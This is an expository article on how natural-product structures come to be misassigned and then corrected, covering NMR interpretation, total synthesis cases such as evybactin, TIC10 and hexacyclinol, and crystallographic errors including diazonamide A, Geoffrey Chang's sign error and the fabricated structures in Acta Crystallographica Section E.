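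Chemists assigned the wrong configuration to brevianamide M, a compound from a mould, on the basis of two sound observations. The two possible arrangements at a stereocentre are labelled R and S. X-ray diffraction had established the relative configuration, which left two mirror images, (2R,13R) and (2S,13S). The numbers identify the carbon atoms. To choose between them, the discoverers broke the molecule down in water and recovered L-phenylalanine, an amino acid with the S arrangement. Its stereocentre had been carbon 13 in brevianamide M, so they chose (2S,13S).

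Four sets of calculations then predicted that (2S,13S) should rotate polarised light in the positive direction, but the measured rotation was −147.7°. According to Chhetri and colleagues, the treatment with water in the experiment meant to identify the compound probably flipped carbon 13 before the molecule broke apart. Calculations predicted that more than 92% of the molecules would flip. The natural compound was (2R,13R).

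Chemists can publish a wrong structure even after considering the right one. The chemists who discovered brevianamide M had only two candidates left, one of them right, and rejected the right one on evidence that turned out to be misleading.

In other cases nobody had evidence either way. The original paper on cephalosporolide H, a fungal compound, did not discuss one stereocentre that lay far from the others. Evidence can also be missing for a compound's constitution, meaning which atoms are bonded to which. Tristichone C, from a red alga, contains a bromine and a chlorine, and its discoverers gave no experimental evidence for which atom occupied which position. Later calculations favoured the opposite placement.

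Khatri Chhetri and colleagues made a related mistake themselves. One paper they reviewed contained two versions of a structure, which differed in the direction of one hydrogen. They assumed the version in the supplement was right and printed it. They later acknowledged in *Correction* (Khatri Chhetri, Lavoie and colleagues, 2018) that the right version was the one in the main text.

### Structures that broke the rules of chemistry

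Nudicaulins are the pigments that make Iceland poppy petals yellow. The structure first published for nudicaulin I was severely strained. It also interrupted the shared system of electrons that lets a molecule absorb visible light, so a compound with that structure should have been colourless. The flower's colour was therefore a reason to doubt the structure even before chemists revised it using NMR data, chemical reactions and circular dichroism.

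The discoverers of the madurastatins, which bacteria use to take up iron, proposed that the compounds contained an aziridine, a three-membered ring containing nitrogen. They thought this ring was essential to the compounds' antibacterial activity. The HMBC links fitted an aziridine and a five-membered ring containing nitrogen and oxygen equally well. But carbons in an aziridine should appear at about 33 to 44 ppm, and the measured values were 67.2 and 69.4 ppm, which was evidence against the aziridine. Other groups still reported aziridines in related compounds before anyone corrected the error.

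McAlpine, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The value of universally available raw NMR data*, write that chemists still publish natural products that are chemically impossible or too unstable to isolate. Correcting them sometimes takes only basic organic chemistry. In one example, a team saw a doubled set of NMR signals and explained it as a compound changing back and forth into an isomer, but the supposed isomer was the same molecule drawn another way. Such structures seem to be a bigger problem in some fields than in others. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the marine survey found far fewer "impossible" structures among compounds from the sea than among those from land.

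Referees and editors also let these structures through. Readers can rarely tell whether a referee objected, because most journals keep referees' reports confidential. Rejecting every odd structure would not solve the problem, because some are correct. McAlpine and colleagues give the example of the β-lactam antibiotics, which include penicillin. The unusual ring in these antibiotics is real, and chemists took a long time to abandon a rival structure without it.

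### Poor instruments or early stopping

Chhetri and colleagues attribute these errors more to chemists stopping at the first structure that fitted than to instruments providing too little information. They argue that chemists who collect data to confirm a structure they already have in mind lose sight of the need to rule out others. Al-Hamoud also blames interpretation more than equipment.

The most direct way to separate the two is to check whether the original data were good enough. Elyashberg and colleagues did this for twelve compounds and report that, in every case, their program and more detailed calculations would have made synthesis unnecessary. They describe all twelve as revisions, but the original structure of one, clionastatin A, was correct. For five of the other eleven, they had the original two-dimensional NMR data, and the program ranked the right constitution first in all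 five, so those cases did not require better instruments.

The remaining six cases are weaker evidence. They lacked two-dimensional data, so the program had to take part of its input from the published structure, which was wrong. For one compound, the correct structure ranked second until further calculations moved it to first. In all eleven cases, Elyashberg and colleagues knew the answer in advance, which could have influenced choices such as how many long links to allow. Elyashberg works for the company that sells the program.

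In other cases the measurements themselves were a problem. Cryptospirolepine, an alkaloid from a West African shrub, has few hydrogens for its size, and standard NMR methods depend on hydrogens. The discoverers also had very little of it. Doubts arose twelve years later, when members of the same research group examined an old sample that had broken down in its sealed tube. NMR experiments that can trace bonds from carbon to carbon then supported a different structure. But the original data had included a strong link across four bonds, which should have raised suspicion. The discoverers of myrtucommulone K, from the myrtle shrub, seem to have confused carbons with similar shifts, probably because the HMBC spectrum had to cover such a wide range that its resolution was poor.

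Chemists still misassign structures with modern equipment, as cases both in the 2018 to 2025 collection by Beduru and Kutateladze and elsewhere show. Youssef and colleagues, for instance, recorded the spectra of the magnificines on a 600 MHz instrument. Newer software doesn't always prevent these errors either. The discoverers of the delavatones, two plant compounds, supported their structures with calculated shifts and a statistical test, but the Denver group still revised one stereocentre in each.

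But these cases were all chosen for being wrong, so they leave out the structures that chemists got right because of better equipment. Better equipment also changes which molecules chemists attempt. Yoo and colleagues note that NMR can now handle nanomole amounts of a natural product, less than a thousandth of a milligram for most such compounds. If chemists use that sensitivity to study scarcer and more difficult molecules, the error rate could stay level even though the instruments make any given structure easier to solve.

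The argument that chemists published wrong structures because they stopped too early has the same weakness. Reviewers look back at a wrong structure and find that nobody had tested the alternative. To blame the habit, they would also need to know how often chemists who published correct structures had tested alternatives. If most of them had also stopped at the first structure that fitted, the habit would turn up in nearly every misassignment even if it did not make errors more likely. None of these reviews includes that comparison, which would require giving analysts a mix of original spectra from correct and incorrect structures without telling them which were which.

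## Testing a structure by making the molecule

Once chemists have made a molecule with the proposed structure by total synthesis, they can compare its measurements, such as its NMR spectrum, with those of the natural substance. They can see whether the two match without interpreting every signal correctly. Both samples need the same solvent, acidity and temperature, because all three can shift NMR signals. If any of the natural sample is left, chemists can also mix it with the synthetic one and run the mixture through a chromatography column, where different compounds usually take different times to pass through. Two peaks mean that the samples are different compounds, but a single peak is weaker evidence that they are the same, because some isomers pass through at the same speed.

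### What a match or a mismatch proves

If the spectra of the synthetic compound differ from those of the original sample, the proposed structure is wrong, provided the synthesis made the intended molecule. Chemists try to make sure it did by starting from compounds of known configuration, changing one part of the molecule at a time and checking the intermediates.

Spectra of related compounds can also help check whether a synthesis made the intended molecule, as they did for elatenyne, a compound from a red alga. Its discoverers proposed in 1986 that it had two fused six-membered rings. *Recent Synthetic Studies Leading to Structural Revisions of Marine Natural Products* (Usami, 2009) describes how Burton's group made that structure and found that its spectra didn't match those of the natural compound. The group had already made many compounds with fused six-membered rings and many with two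 linked five-membered rings, the rival structure. The carbons where the rings meet gave signals below 76 ppm in the fused type and above it in the linked type. In the synthetic product these signals were at 71.3 and 71.4 ppm, so the group had probably made the fused structure it intended. In the natural compound they were at 80.0 and 79.5 ppm, which suggested that elatenyne has linked rings.

A second synthesis by a different route gives further protection against error, because the same accident is unlikely to happen in both. In 2021 two groups independently made dysiherbol A, a sponge compound, by different routes. Both concluded that the published four-ring structure was wrong and that the compound has a fifth ring, closed by an oxygen atom, according to Ha, Kim and Paek (2022) in *Recent Achievements in Total Synthesis for Integral Structural Revisions of Marine Natural Products*.

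A match between a synthetic sample and the natural compound supports a proposed structure only to the extent that rival structures would have given different data. Mirror images are the clearest example. De Brabander's group made a revised structure of palmerolide A, an anticancer compound from a sea squirt, and all the data matched except the circular dichroism. The group had made the mirror image of the natural compound. The difference in circular dichroism gave them the absolute configuration, which NMR alone would not have determined.

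Other rival structures have spectra so similar that a careless comparison misses the difference. After chemists had disproved the first structure of synargentolide A, a plant compound, another group synthesised a different stereoisomer and judged by eye that its hydrogen spectrum matched. Chhetri and colleagues report that later researchers extracted exact shifts and couplings (the spacings within split signals) from both spectra and found small differences that were enough to rule out the second structure as well. In 2017, chemists synthesised the published structure of chrysamide B, a fungal compound, without noticing anything wrong. A year later another group made a version from the mirror-image form of the amino acid alanine, and both its spectra and X-ray diffraction supported the new structure.

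### Two antibiotics, each with one wrong stereocentre

Evybactin is an antibiotic that acts strongly against the tuberculosis bacterium. It comes from *Photorhabdus*, bacteria that live in nematode worms, and consists of 12 amino acids, some joined in a ring. Its discoverers had worked out the structure from NMR, fragment masses and the bacteria's genes for making it. In *Total Synthesis and Structural Reassignment of the Antitubercular Natural Product Evybactin* (2024), Lysenko, Son and colleagues synthesised the published structure because they wanted a larger supply. They made 13 milligrams and were surprised to find that it had almost no effect on the tuberculosis bacterium.

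Inactivity alone does not show that a structure is wrong, so the team compared the synthetic and natural compounds directly. The two left the chromatography column at different times and had different NMR spectra. But their fragment masses agreed, so the amino acids were in the right order and the error was probably in the configuration. Most amino acids exist in two mirror-image forms, L and D. The team broke both compounds down into amino acids and attached a reagent that makes the two forms distinguishable. One amino acid, a methylhistidine, appeared to be D in natural evybactin instead of L. The team then rechecked the genes and found instructions for converting that amino acid from L to D, which the original analysis had missed.

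They then made the D version. It left the column together with natural evybactin, its NMR spectra matched and its activity returned.

Synthesis also corrected the structure of GE81112A, an antibiotic made of four amino acids. Jürjens, Schuler and colleagues, in *Total Synthesis and Structural Revision of the Antibiotic Tetrapeptide GE81112A*, made the published structure and found that it had no activity. Its NMR spectra differed from those of the natural compound mainly in one ring. A hydrogen that appears at 4.40 ppm in the natural compound was at 3.70 ppm in the synthetic one. Carbon signals in the ring differed too, one of them by 4 ppm. The genes for making GE81112A showed no sign of an enzyme that would flip the first of the ring's two stereocentres, so the team suspected the second, which carries the hydroxyl group. When they inverted it, every carbon signal in the ring matched the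 published value to the nearest 0.1 ppm.

The table gives the lowest concentration that stopped bacterial growth, in micrograms per millilitre, so smaller numbers mean a stronger antibiotic.

| Compound and bacterium | Natural | Published structure | Revised structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evybactin, *M. tuberculosis* | 0.25 | 128 | 0.25 |
| Evybactin, ordinary *E. coli* | 8 | over 128 | 8 |
| Evybactin, *E. coli* with a leaky outer membrane | 0.0625 | 0.8 | 0.0625 |
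| GE81112A, *E. coli* in a nutrient-poor medium | 0.06 | over 64 | under 0.03 |
| GE81112A, *M. catarrhalis* | 2 | over 64 | 16 |

The wrong isomer of evybactin was only about 13 times weaker than the natural compound against the leaky *E. coli*, so Al-Hamoud goes too far in describing both cases as a single stereocentre separating a wholly inactive compound from a fully active one. Lysenko and colleagues suggest that the wrong isomer can still act on its target, the enzyme DNA gyrase, but that the protein that carries evybactin into the tuberculosis bacterium may not transport it. Their model of the antibiotic bound to the enzyme hardly changed when they swapped the isomers. A test on the isolated enzyme might therefore have made the wrong structure look right.

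The wrong isomer of GE81112A failed to inhibit protein production even in broken-up *E. coli* cells, where it had no membrane to cross. But the compound synthesized with the revised structure was eight times weaker than the natural one against *M. catarrhalis*, although Jürjens and colleagues describe the match in activity as complete. They were comparing their results with figures another laboratory had published years earlier, and the results of such tests vary between laboratories. The NMR agreement is much better evidence for the structure than the activity is.

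### Choosing which isomers to make

Evybactin and GE81112A each needed only one more synthesis, because other evidence identified the misassigned stereocentre. Halisphingosine A, from a marine sponge, needed far more. It is a long chain with an amino group, hydroxyl groups and a double bond. *Synthesis and antiproliferative effect of the proposed stereoisomer of the marine sponge* describes the first synthesis of the proposed structure. The route took 11 steps, and some of the product's carbon NMR signals differed from those of the natural compound.

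Those differences did not show where the error lay. The revised structure has three stereocentres and a double bond with two possible arrangements, which makes 16 possibilities for each position of the double bond along the chain. The position first proposed was also wrong. Al-Hamoud reports that Sauer and colleagues made 32 isomers before they settled the structure. Several isomers with the double bond in different places had the same mass and took the same time to pass through the chromatography column, so Sauer's team recommended testing synthetic isomers mixed with the natural sample and comparing NMR spectra.

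Chemists can shorten such a search by looking at where the spectra disagree. Amphidinolide A comes from a single-celled alga. Its discoverers obtained 7.5 milligrams from 1,000 litres of culture and in 1991 proposed its relative configuration. Feng (2022), in *Structural Revision of Natural Products*, recounts how three groups synthesised the proposed structure and found that it did not match the natural product. Trost's group then examined the molecule region by region. In the proposed structure, the signals of two hydrogens, numbered 9 and 11, differed from those of the natural product by 0.29 and 0.25 ppm. Changing stereocentres in a distant part of the molecule left hydrogen 9 off by at least 0.28 ppm. In an isomer with a different arrangement close to these hydrogens, both errors fell to 0.05 ppm or less, but small differences remained elsewhere. The group's eighth new isomer combined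 the best-matching arrangement of each region. All its carbon signals were within 0.1 ppm of the natural ones, and all but two of its hydrogen signals were within 0.01 ppm.

Chemists can't synthesise every possible isomer of the largest molecules. Benthol A has 35 stereocentres and four double bonds that can each take two arrangements, which allows 2³⁹ stereoisomers, or about 550 billion. In 2026 Fürstner's group synthesised both the published structure and the correct one, and found that the discoverers had got only one position wrong, carbon 40 (Max-Planck-Institut für Kohlenforschung's *How hard can that be?*). The search was feasible only because the original assignment was almost entirely right.

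### A drug candidate with the wrong structure

TIC10 is a synthetic compound, so there was no natural sample to match. A 1973 patent described it as a possible treatment for seizures and gave very little evidence for its structure. The compound later entered a database of the US National Cancer Institute, and in 2013 researchers reported that it was active against cancer cells. According to Feng, they checked the structure only by mass spectrometry, which could not have distinguished it from an isomer. They patented its use against cancer, and the company Oncoceutics licensed the patent.

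In 2014 chemists at the Scripps Research Institute synthesised the structure in the patent and found that it lacked the activity. The active compound was an isomer with its rings in a branched arrangement instead of a straight line. Scripps filed a competing patent on the correct structure, and the legal dispute was still unresolved when Chhetri and colleagues published their review in 2018.

The 2013 experiments had used an active sample, so their results still applied to the substance in that sample. The wrong structure mattered to anyone who wanted to make the compound from the drawing, design variants of it or own the rights to it. Development continued under the name ONC201 and later dordaviprone. In August 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration gave dordaviprone accelerated approval for a rare brain tumour, diffuse midline glioma with a particular mutation.

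TIC10 also shows that synthesis alone does not prove a structure. The chemists behind the 1973 patent had made the compound themselves, but a reaction can join atoms in an unexpected place. Without good spectra of the product, a chemist can only assume that it has the expected structure.

### Hexacyclinol

In 2002 chemists in Jena, Germany, reported isolating 25 milligrams of a new compound, which they named hexacyclinol, from a Siberian mushroom. They pieced together its skeleton from links in COSY and HMBC spectra. Their proposed structure included a highly strained endoperoxide, a bridge of two oxygen atoms bonded to each other, partly because of the positions of two hydrogen signals.

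James La Clair, as sole author, reported a synthesis of this structure in February 2006. His abstract, reproduced in Chem-Station (2006), presents hexacyclinol and a stereoisomer as products of the same route. Feng counts 39 steps, with an average yield of 89% and more than three grams of the final intermediate. The paper lacked procedures and measurements for the intermediates, and carbon spectra for all three final products. La Clair wrote in a footnote that a contractor had recorded the hydrogen spectra and, against his wishes, had added the solvent's peak to one of them in the wrong place.

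Later that year Scott Rychnovsky calculated the carbon shifts that the published structure should give. For three similar natural products, the same method had been off by an average of 1.5 to 2 ppm. For hexacyclinol the average error was 6.8 ppm, with five carbons off by more than 10 ppm and one by 22 ppm. Rychnovsky proposed a structure with two epoxides (three-membered rings containing an oxygen) in place of the endoperoxide, which reduced the average error to 1.8 ppm. He suggested that hexacyclinol had formed when panepophenanthrin, another compound in the same mushroom, was exposed to acid and methanol, a common solvent.

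Porco, Su and Lei, in *Total Synthesis and Structure Assignment of (+)-Hexacyclinol*, tested the new structure by making the molecule. Its spectra matched those of the natural compound from the Jena institute. The chemist Paul Docherty was already discussing the result on 27 July, less than six months after La Clair's paper appeared. Rychnovsky, who had proposed the structure, was also a co-author, but the test compared measured spectra and did not rely on the calculation. The work gave less support to the explanation of where hexacyclinol came from, because panepophenanthrin did not turn into it in mildly acidic methanol. The team had to make hexacyclinol another way.

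La Clair's reported success still needed explaining. Al-Hamoud writes that the first synthesis failed to reproduce the natural compound's spectra, which would make hexacyclinol an ordinary mismatch, but the response at the time does not fit that account. Docherty (2006), in *Total Synthesis of Hexacyclinol*, remarked that if La Clair had made the original target and then found that the data did not match, it would hardly have been the first such case. But La Clair had reported making hexacyclinol itself, with a structure that turned out to be wrong.

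Two different molecules could in principle have nearly identical spectra, but later calculations predicted many differences between these two structures in both their hydrogen and carbon spectra. The synthesis might instead have produced a different molecule from the one intended, or the published spectra might not have belonged to its product. Docherty pointed out that finding out would require repeating the synthesis exactly, but the paper did not contain the necessary procedures.

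The journal retracted La Clair's paper in 2012, with his agreement. Retraction Watch's *Chemistry journal and author retract paper dogged by questions since its publication* (2012) quotes the notice, which says the supporting information lacked the procedures, data for the intermediates and important NMR spectra needed to validate the synthetic claims. The notice does not allege fabrication. La Clair told Retraction Watch that many published syntheses had similar gaps, and that journals needed better ways to check spectra and publish raw data.

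Chemists replaced the wrong structure within months, but the retraction took six years. They could correct the structure without knowing what had happened in La Clair's laboratory, because they had the natural compound's spectra and could make the molecule with the alternative structure. To check the first synthesis, they would have needed La Clair's own records.

### Synthesis as the arbiter

The synthetic chemists Nicolaou and Snyder argued for testing structures by synthesis in their 2005 review of misassigned natural products, which includes their own work on two marine compounds, diazonamide A and azaspiracid-1. According to Al-Hamoud's summary, they concluded that synthesis definitively settles a structure when spectra leave it ambiguous. They also worried, according to Ha and colleagues, that a wrong structure would mislead chemists about how an organism makes the compound and cause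 needless expense. In *A Minimalist NMR Approach for the Structural Revision of Mucoxin*, Yan, Garzan and colleagues similarly call synthesis the "gold standard", but for the many compounds that do not crystallise and so cannot be checked by X-ray diffraction.

The cases above mostly support Nicolaou and Snyder. Synthesis exposed errors that NMR, fragment masses and genetic evidence had not revealed, and it produced more of the corrections in the marine survey than any other method. But the hexacyclinol case shows that a published synthesis needs checking like any other claim, and the synargentolide A case shows that chemists can also misjudge how well the synthetic compound matches the natural product.

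Even a careful comparison can end in a near match. About 15 months after the discovery of boholamide A, a potential anticancer compound from a mollusc, chemists synthesised the published structure and found that it did not match the natural compound. Inverting one stereocentre made the hydrogen spectrum identical to the natural one, but two carbon signals still differed slightly from the reported values. Ha and colleagues consider the new structure the most plausible so far.

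Synthesis is also slow and loses much of the material along the way. Chemists needed 23 steps to make the revised structure of dolastatin 19, a sea hare compound that slows the growth of cancer cells, and their overall yield was 1.7%. That is an average of about 84% per step, so a route can lose nearly all its material even when the individual steps work well. In the first synthesis of GE81112A, two of the last steps took seven days each.

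Chemists seldom synthesise a molecule only to check its structure. Usami lists their usual aims as establishing the absolute configuration, supplying material for biological tests and taking on a difficult molecule. Lysenko and colleagues developed a route that yields more than 200 milligrams of evybactin at a time, enough to study it as a possible drug. Attributing all of that work to the correction of one stereocentre would overstate the effort spent on checking the structure.

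## What crystallography settles and where it has gone wrong

X-ray diffraction can confirm or refute a structure without anyone synthesizing the molecule. With a good crystal, it locates nearly all the atoms in one experiment. But the crystallographer still has to decide which element each atom is, and some well-known errors began with a wrong choice.

### From spots to atoms

A crystal is a regular stack of identical boxes, called unit cells, each containing the same arrangement of atoms. Electrons in the atoms scatter X-rays, and the scattered waves reinforce one another in certain directions, where a detector records spots. The positions of the spots give the size and shape of the unit cell, and their brightness depends on where the atoms lie inside it.

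To calculate those positions, the crystallographer needs the height of the wave behind each spot and its phase, which describes how far its crests are shifted relative to the other waves. The height follows from the brightness, but the detector doesn't record the phase. With both, the electron density ρ at any point (*x*, *y*, *z*) in the cell is

ρ = (1/*V*) Σ |*F*| cos[2π(*hx* + *ky* + *lz*) − φ].

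Here *V* is the volume of the cell, the whole numbers *h*, *k* and *l* label a spot, |*F*| is the height of its wave and φ is its phase. The sum covers all the spots. For small molecules, programs recover the phases from statistical relationships among the measured intensities. According to Spek's *Structure validation in chemical crystallography* (2009), these methods have essentially solved the problem for good crystals.

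The crystallographer places an atom at each peak in the resulting three-dimensional map. A program then adjusts the atoms' positions, and how far vibration seems to smear each one, until the calculated pattern fits the measured one. The R factor expresses the remaining mismatch as a fraction of the total measured |*F*|. Later maps use phases calculated from the model, so a wrong choice early on can affect them.

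Crystallography is normally very reliable because crystallographers collect far more data than they need. Clegg (2021), in *Distortions, deviations and alternative facts*, gives a usual minimum of six to eight independent measurements for every number the program adjusts, and 20 or more with modern equipment. A misplaced atom will usually spoil the fit, but assigning the wrong element to a correctly placed atom may not. Raymond and Girolami (2023), in *Pathological crystal structures*, warn that incorrect structures often have good R factors.

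### Choices left to the crystallographer

X-rays scatter from electrons, so elements with similar numbers of electrons look alike. Raymond and Girolami's rough rule is that two elements are hard to tell apart if their atomic numbers differ by less than 10%. Nitrogen (7) and oxygen (8) are just far enough apart that good data may distinguish them. If the crystallographer picks the wrong element, the program compensates by changing how spread out the atom's electrons are in the model, and the fit can still look acceptable.

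In 2007 Fang and colleagues reported a "novel heterocyclic compound" with two fused rings of carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. A reader recognised the crystal as borax, a common mineral. The supposed carbons were boron and the supposed nitrogens were oxygen. None of the starting materials contained boron, but Raymond and Girolami suggest that it may have leached out of a glass vessel. The supposed nitrogens had shown unusually little smearing, a sign that they had more electrons than nitrogen atoms do. Automated instruments can also misidentify atoms. In *Evaluation of the Bruker SMART X2S*, a test of one such instrument, the software swapped nitrogen and oxygen in one compound and carbon and nitrogen in another, although the data seemed fine.

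Hydrogen has only one electron, so crystallographers often put hydrogens where they expect them without checking the electron-density map. In 2002 Lambert and colleagues announced a stable form of a positively charged five-carbon ring, which would have been a synthetic breakthrough. Two of the groups on the ring stuck out of its plane, and the team attributed this to crowding in the crystal. Otto and colleagues soon showed that the ring carried two more hydrogens than reported, which made it a much less interesting ion.

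The crystallographer also has to choose among 230 possible symmetries, called space groups. Spek describes a structure that Kahn and colleagues refined without a centre of symmetry, although it has one. They discussed unusual differences between bond lengths in some detail, but these disappeared when they corrected the symmetry.

Molecules can also sit in different positions in different unit cells, which crystallographers call disorder, and the map then shows an average. In 1993 Balch and colleagues reported nitrogen molecules trapped in crystals of an iron compound. Marsh and colleagues noticed that neighbouring pairs of these molecules lay close enough together to form N₄, which would have been a remarkable discovery. The peaks fitted disordered dichloromethane, the solvent, much better. Each of its chlorines has 17 electrons, and spreading them over two sites leaves 8.5 at each, close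 to nitrogen's seven.

Crystallographers determine absolute configuration from slight differences in brightness between pairs of opposite spots, which are larger when the crystal contains heavier atoms. Researchers can also misread the result. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2013 that X-ray analysis had "unequivocally" established the absolute configuration of a synthetic compound, and they assigned the rest of the series by analogy. But the space group they reported has a centre of symmetry, so the crystal must have held equal numbers of both mirror images. An analyst at Chemical Abstracts Service noticed the mistake, and the team corrected it.

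### Reliable on average

Most crystal structures are ordinary and probably right. Crystallography can be very reliable overall and still be much less reliable for the structures that attract attention. Suppose a database holds 10,000 structures and 1% contain a wrong atom. Suppose also that half of those errors create a feature nobody has seen before, while only one correct structure in a thousand has such a feature. The database will then contain 50 false novelties and about ten real ones, so about five out of six of its unprecedented features are mistakes, even though 99% of its structures are right.

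These numbers are invented, but Clegg found the same pattern in the Cambridge Structural Database, the main collection of crystal structures of small molecules. His group had found benzene rings with badly distorted bond angles in some iron compounds, so he searched the database for others. He found several hundred severely distorted structures. Almost 30% were molecules of toluene, a solvent. Most of the distortions resulted from poorly modelled disorder or other faults, although the distortion in his own compounds was real. Chung and Lah (2026) point out in *Hunting Structural Demons in Digital Reticular Chemistry* that searches for exceptional porous materials also depend on accurate crystal structures.

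Raymond and Girolami treat an unprecedented feature as a reason to consider other explanations. In 2015 Ackermann and colleagues reported a crystal structure showing a hydroxide ion partway through bonding to carbon dioxide. The new carbon–oxygen bond was 1.563 ångströms long (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre), but such bonds are almost always shorter than 1.40 Å. A length of 1.563 Å is normal for a bond between two carbons, and the crystal was in fact a salt of acetate, the ion in vinegar. Ackermann's team accepted the correction. Many of the other structures that Raymond and Girolami question have no published correction. After a rebuttal of their article, they stood by their earlier suggestion in *Response to the rebuttal of the article Pathological crystal structures* (Raymond and Girolami, 2024).

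### Diazonamide A

In 1990 divers in the Philippines collected about half a pound of a jelly-like sea animal, *Diazona angulata*. William Fenical's group at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography isolated two compounds from it, diazonamides A and B, and found that tiny amounts of A killed colon cancer cells. Neither compound formed crystals good enough for crystallography. Science Notes' *Diazonamide* (2002) describes how the group made a derivative of diazonamide B that crystallised, and sent it to Jon Clardy at Cornell University. Clardy's team determined the derivative's structure, then worked out the structures of A and B by comparing that structure with other data on the natural compounds. They published the result in 1991.

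About a dozen laboratories tried to synthesise diazonamide A. One of the chemists, Joe Konopelski, remembered it as a structure "like no one has seen before". He tried to build it from a plastic model kit, but couldn't close all the bonds. Such kits are only approximate, so he went ahead with the synthesis.

Patrick Harran's group in Dallas synthesized the molecule with the published structure in 2001. It killed cancer cells, but it broke down quickly and behaved differently from the natural compound in other tests. The group then reinterpreted the data behind the original assignment. The revised structure has a nitrogen in place of an oxygen in the middle of the molecule, an extra ring and a different group at one end.

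Raymond and Girolami trace the error to an NH group that the crystallographers had taken for oxygen, together with some misassigned NMR signals. An NH group and an oxygen atom are easy to confuse because each has eight electrons. The structure was still less secure because the crystal contained a derivative rather than either natural compound, and chemists had to infer the remaining differences from other data. Harran's group found that the anticancer activity did not depend on the nitrogen, so testing the synthetic product only on cancer cells would not have exposed the mistake.

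*Diazonamide dot-com* (Peczuh, 2016) quotes a rival group's "intense disappointment and frustration" at the revision. Konopelski's starting material contained the oxygen, so his group had to start again to make the true compound. *Chemistry and biology of diazonamide A* (Nicolaou, Chen and colleagues, 2004) reported the first total synthesis of the revised structure and confirmed it.

### A sign error in Geoffrey Chang's laboratory

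Proteins are too large for the methods that recover phases in small molecules. Crystallographers can instead soak heavy atoms into the crystal and use the slight differences in intensity they cause between the spots labelled (*h*, *k*, *l*) and (−*h*, −*k*, −*l*). Geoffrey Chang's laboratory used this method on MsbA and EmrE, two bacterial proteins that carry substances across membranes. The laboratory's own program for converting the measurements swapped the two spots in each pair, which reversed the sign of every difference.

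Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, explains why the error did not produce obvious nonsense. The positions of the heavy atoms always have two mirror-image solutions, and normally only the correct one gives a readable map. With the signs reversed, the wrong solution gives a readable map of the protein's mirror image. Chang's team built a protein of normal handedness into that map and connected some of its segments in the wrong order.

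Jeffrey reproduced the first step by reversing the signs in data from two other proteins. The quality statistics were almost identical for the correct and reversed data. For one protein, the data showed details as small as 1.8 Å, and the reversed map contained amino acids of the wrong handedness, which would have been hard to miss. The original MsbA data reached only 4.5 Å, and at that resolution Jeffrey found it very hard to tell whether the protein's spirals turned left or right.

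Another warning was MsbA's high free R factor, which measures how poorly the model fits spots left out of the fitting. The team attributed the high value to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 overlapping copies of the model at once, which gave the program many more numbers to adjust. The free R factor fell by seven percentage points, but the gap between it and the ordinary R factor widened from 7 to 11 points, a sign of overfitting. Leaving out the weakest spots also made the fit look better.

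Part of MsbA resembles HisP, a protein whose structure was already known. Comparing the two would have been misleading, because the wrong structure of MsbA from *Salmonella* matched HisP slightly better than the corrected structure did. Chang's team knew of the resemblance when they built the model, so HisP may have influenced it, and the match was not independent evidence.

Christopher Higgins, who studied similar proteins, had doubts early on. He told *The Scientist* ("Retractions unsettle structural bio") that his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". In 2006 Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher published a much more detailed structure of a related protein, which exposed the problem. Chang's laboratory retracted five papers in 2006 and 2007. Jeffrey notes that some of the deposited structures gave the position of only one atom per amino acid, which made them hard for outsiders to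 assess.

### What automated checks catch

In the late 1960s a routine crystal structure took months. By 2009, Spek writes, a chemist could collect the data, solve the structure and submit it for publication within a day. The number of structures published each year had risen from about 1,000 in 1967 to more than 35,000 in 2007, but the number of experienced crystallographers did not grow as fast. Many users relied on software they did not fully understand, and many chemical journals no longer had a crystallographer look at the data.

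The International Union of Crystallography responded with checkCIF, a service that examines the standard file in which crystallographers report a structure. PLATON, a program written by Spek, does much of the checking. By 2009 it ran about 400 tests. They check for missing data, overlooked symmetry, empty spaces that could hold solvent, unlikely bond lengths, hydrogens that point the wrong way and bonded atoms with very different amounts of smearing. The service issues alerts graded by seriousness instead of declaring a structure right or wrong, and the crystallographer has to correct or explain each alert.

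These tests expose mistakes. Clegg describes a manuscript in which a nitro group was misidentified as a carboxylic acid and three fluorines as hydroxyl groups. The structure triggered alerts for impossible hydrogen bonds and mismatched smearing, and the journal rejected it. The corrected compound was already known. Spek examined the alerts for 35,760 structures added to the Cambridge database in 2006 and early 2007, and they indicated 384 changes of space group, about 1.1%. This percentage doesn't measure how often the chemistry was wrong, because some missed symmetry does little harm to the structure and a wrong atom can leave the symmetry intact.

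checkCIF cannot supply all the chemical knowledge needed to judge a result. In 2018 Baldo and colleagues reported three compounds with the formula Ni₂[LnCl₆], where Ln stands for a rare-earth metal. The crystals were really a well-known purple complex of nickel and ammonia. Every atom in the model had about 2.3 times too many electrons. The program multiplies the whole calculated pattern by a single scale factor, so it could absorb the error almost completely. Fanwick (2023), in *Mythical compounds*, uses this case to argue that valid crystallography doesn't guarantee correct chemistry. Raymond and Girolami note that a simple measurement of the elements present would have revealed the error at once.

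### Fabricated structures

While testing new versions of the software on old papers from *Acta Crystallographica Section E*, Spek found strange alerts and metal atoms at unusual distances from their neighbours. Some supposedly different compounds had the same diffraction data. In an *Editorial* by Harrison, Simpson and Weil (2009), the journal announced that at least 70 structures were fakes. In its January 2010 issue, it retracted 41 papers from one group at Jinggangshan University in China and 29 from another. It later retracted 11 more, according to Retraction Watch's *Crystal myth*.

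The fabricators took a genuine set of measurements, usually from a published structure, and replaced one or more atoms, turning copper into zinc or nickel, or a hydroxyl group into fluorine. They made 18 different "compounds" from one data set. To avoid detection, they also changed the dimensions of the unit cell by less than 4% and deleted some of the diffraction spots.

The measurements came from a real crystal, so the R factors, though worse than they should have been, were not bad enough to cause alarm. Referees accepted some structures that were chemically impossible. Editors had rejected others, but assumed each was an isolated case of incompetence or an honest mistake. Checking one file at a time could not reveal that several papers used the same data. Investigators established this with a program that compared two data sets directly, which was possible only because the journal required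 authors to deposit their measurements.

Chemists can also check a published structure without relying on the diffraction data. Starting from that structure, they calculate the arrangement with the lowest energy and measure how far the atoms move. Van de Streek and Neumann (2010), in *Validation of experimental molecular crystal structures with dispersion-corrected density functional theory calculations*, considered whether this would have exposed the 70 fakes. They left out 45 that were inorganic or contained metals. In 20 of the organic ones, the atoms moved by about 0.5 Å, which is clearly too far, though the fabricators could have blamed misplaced hydrogens.

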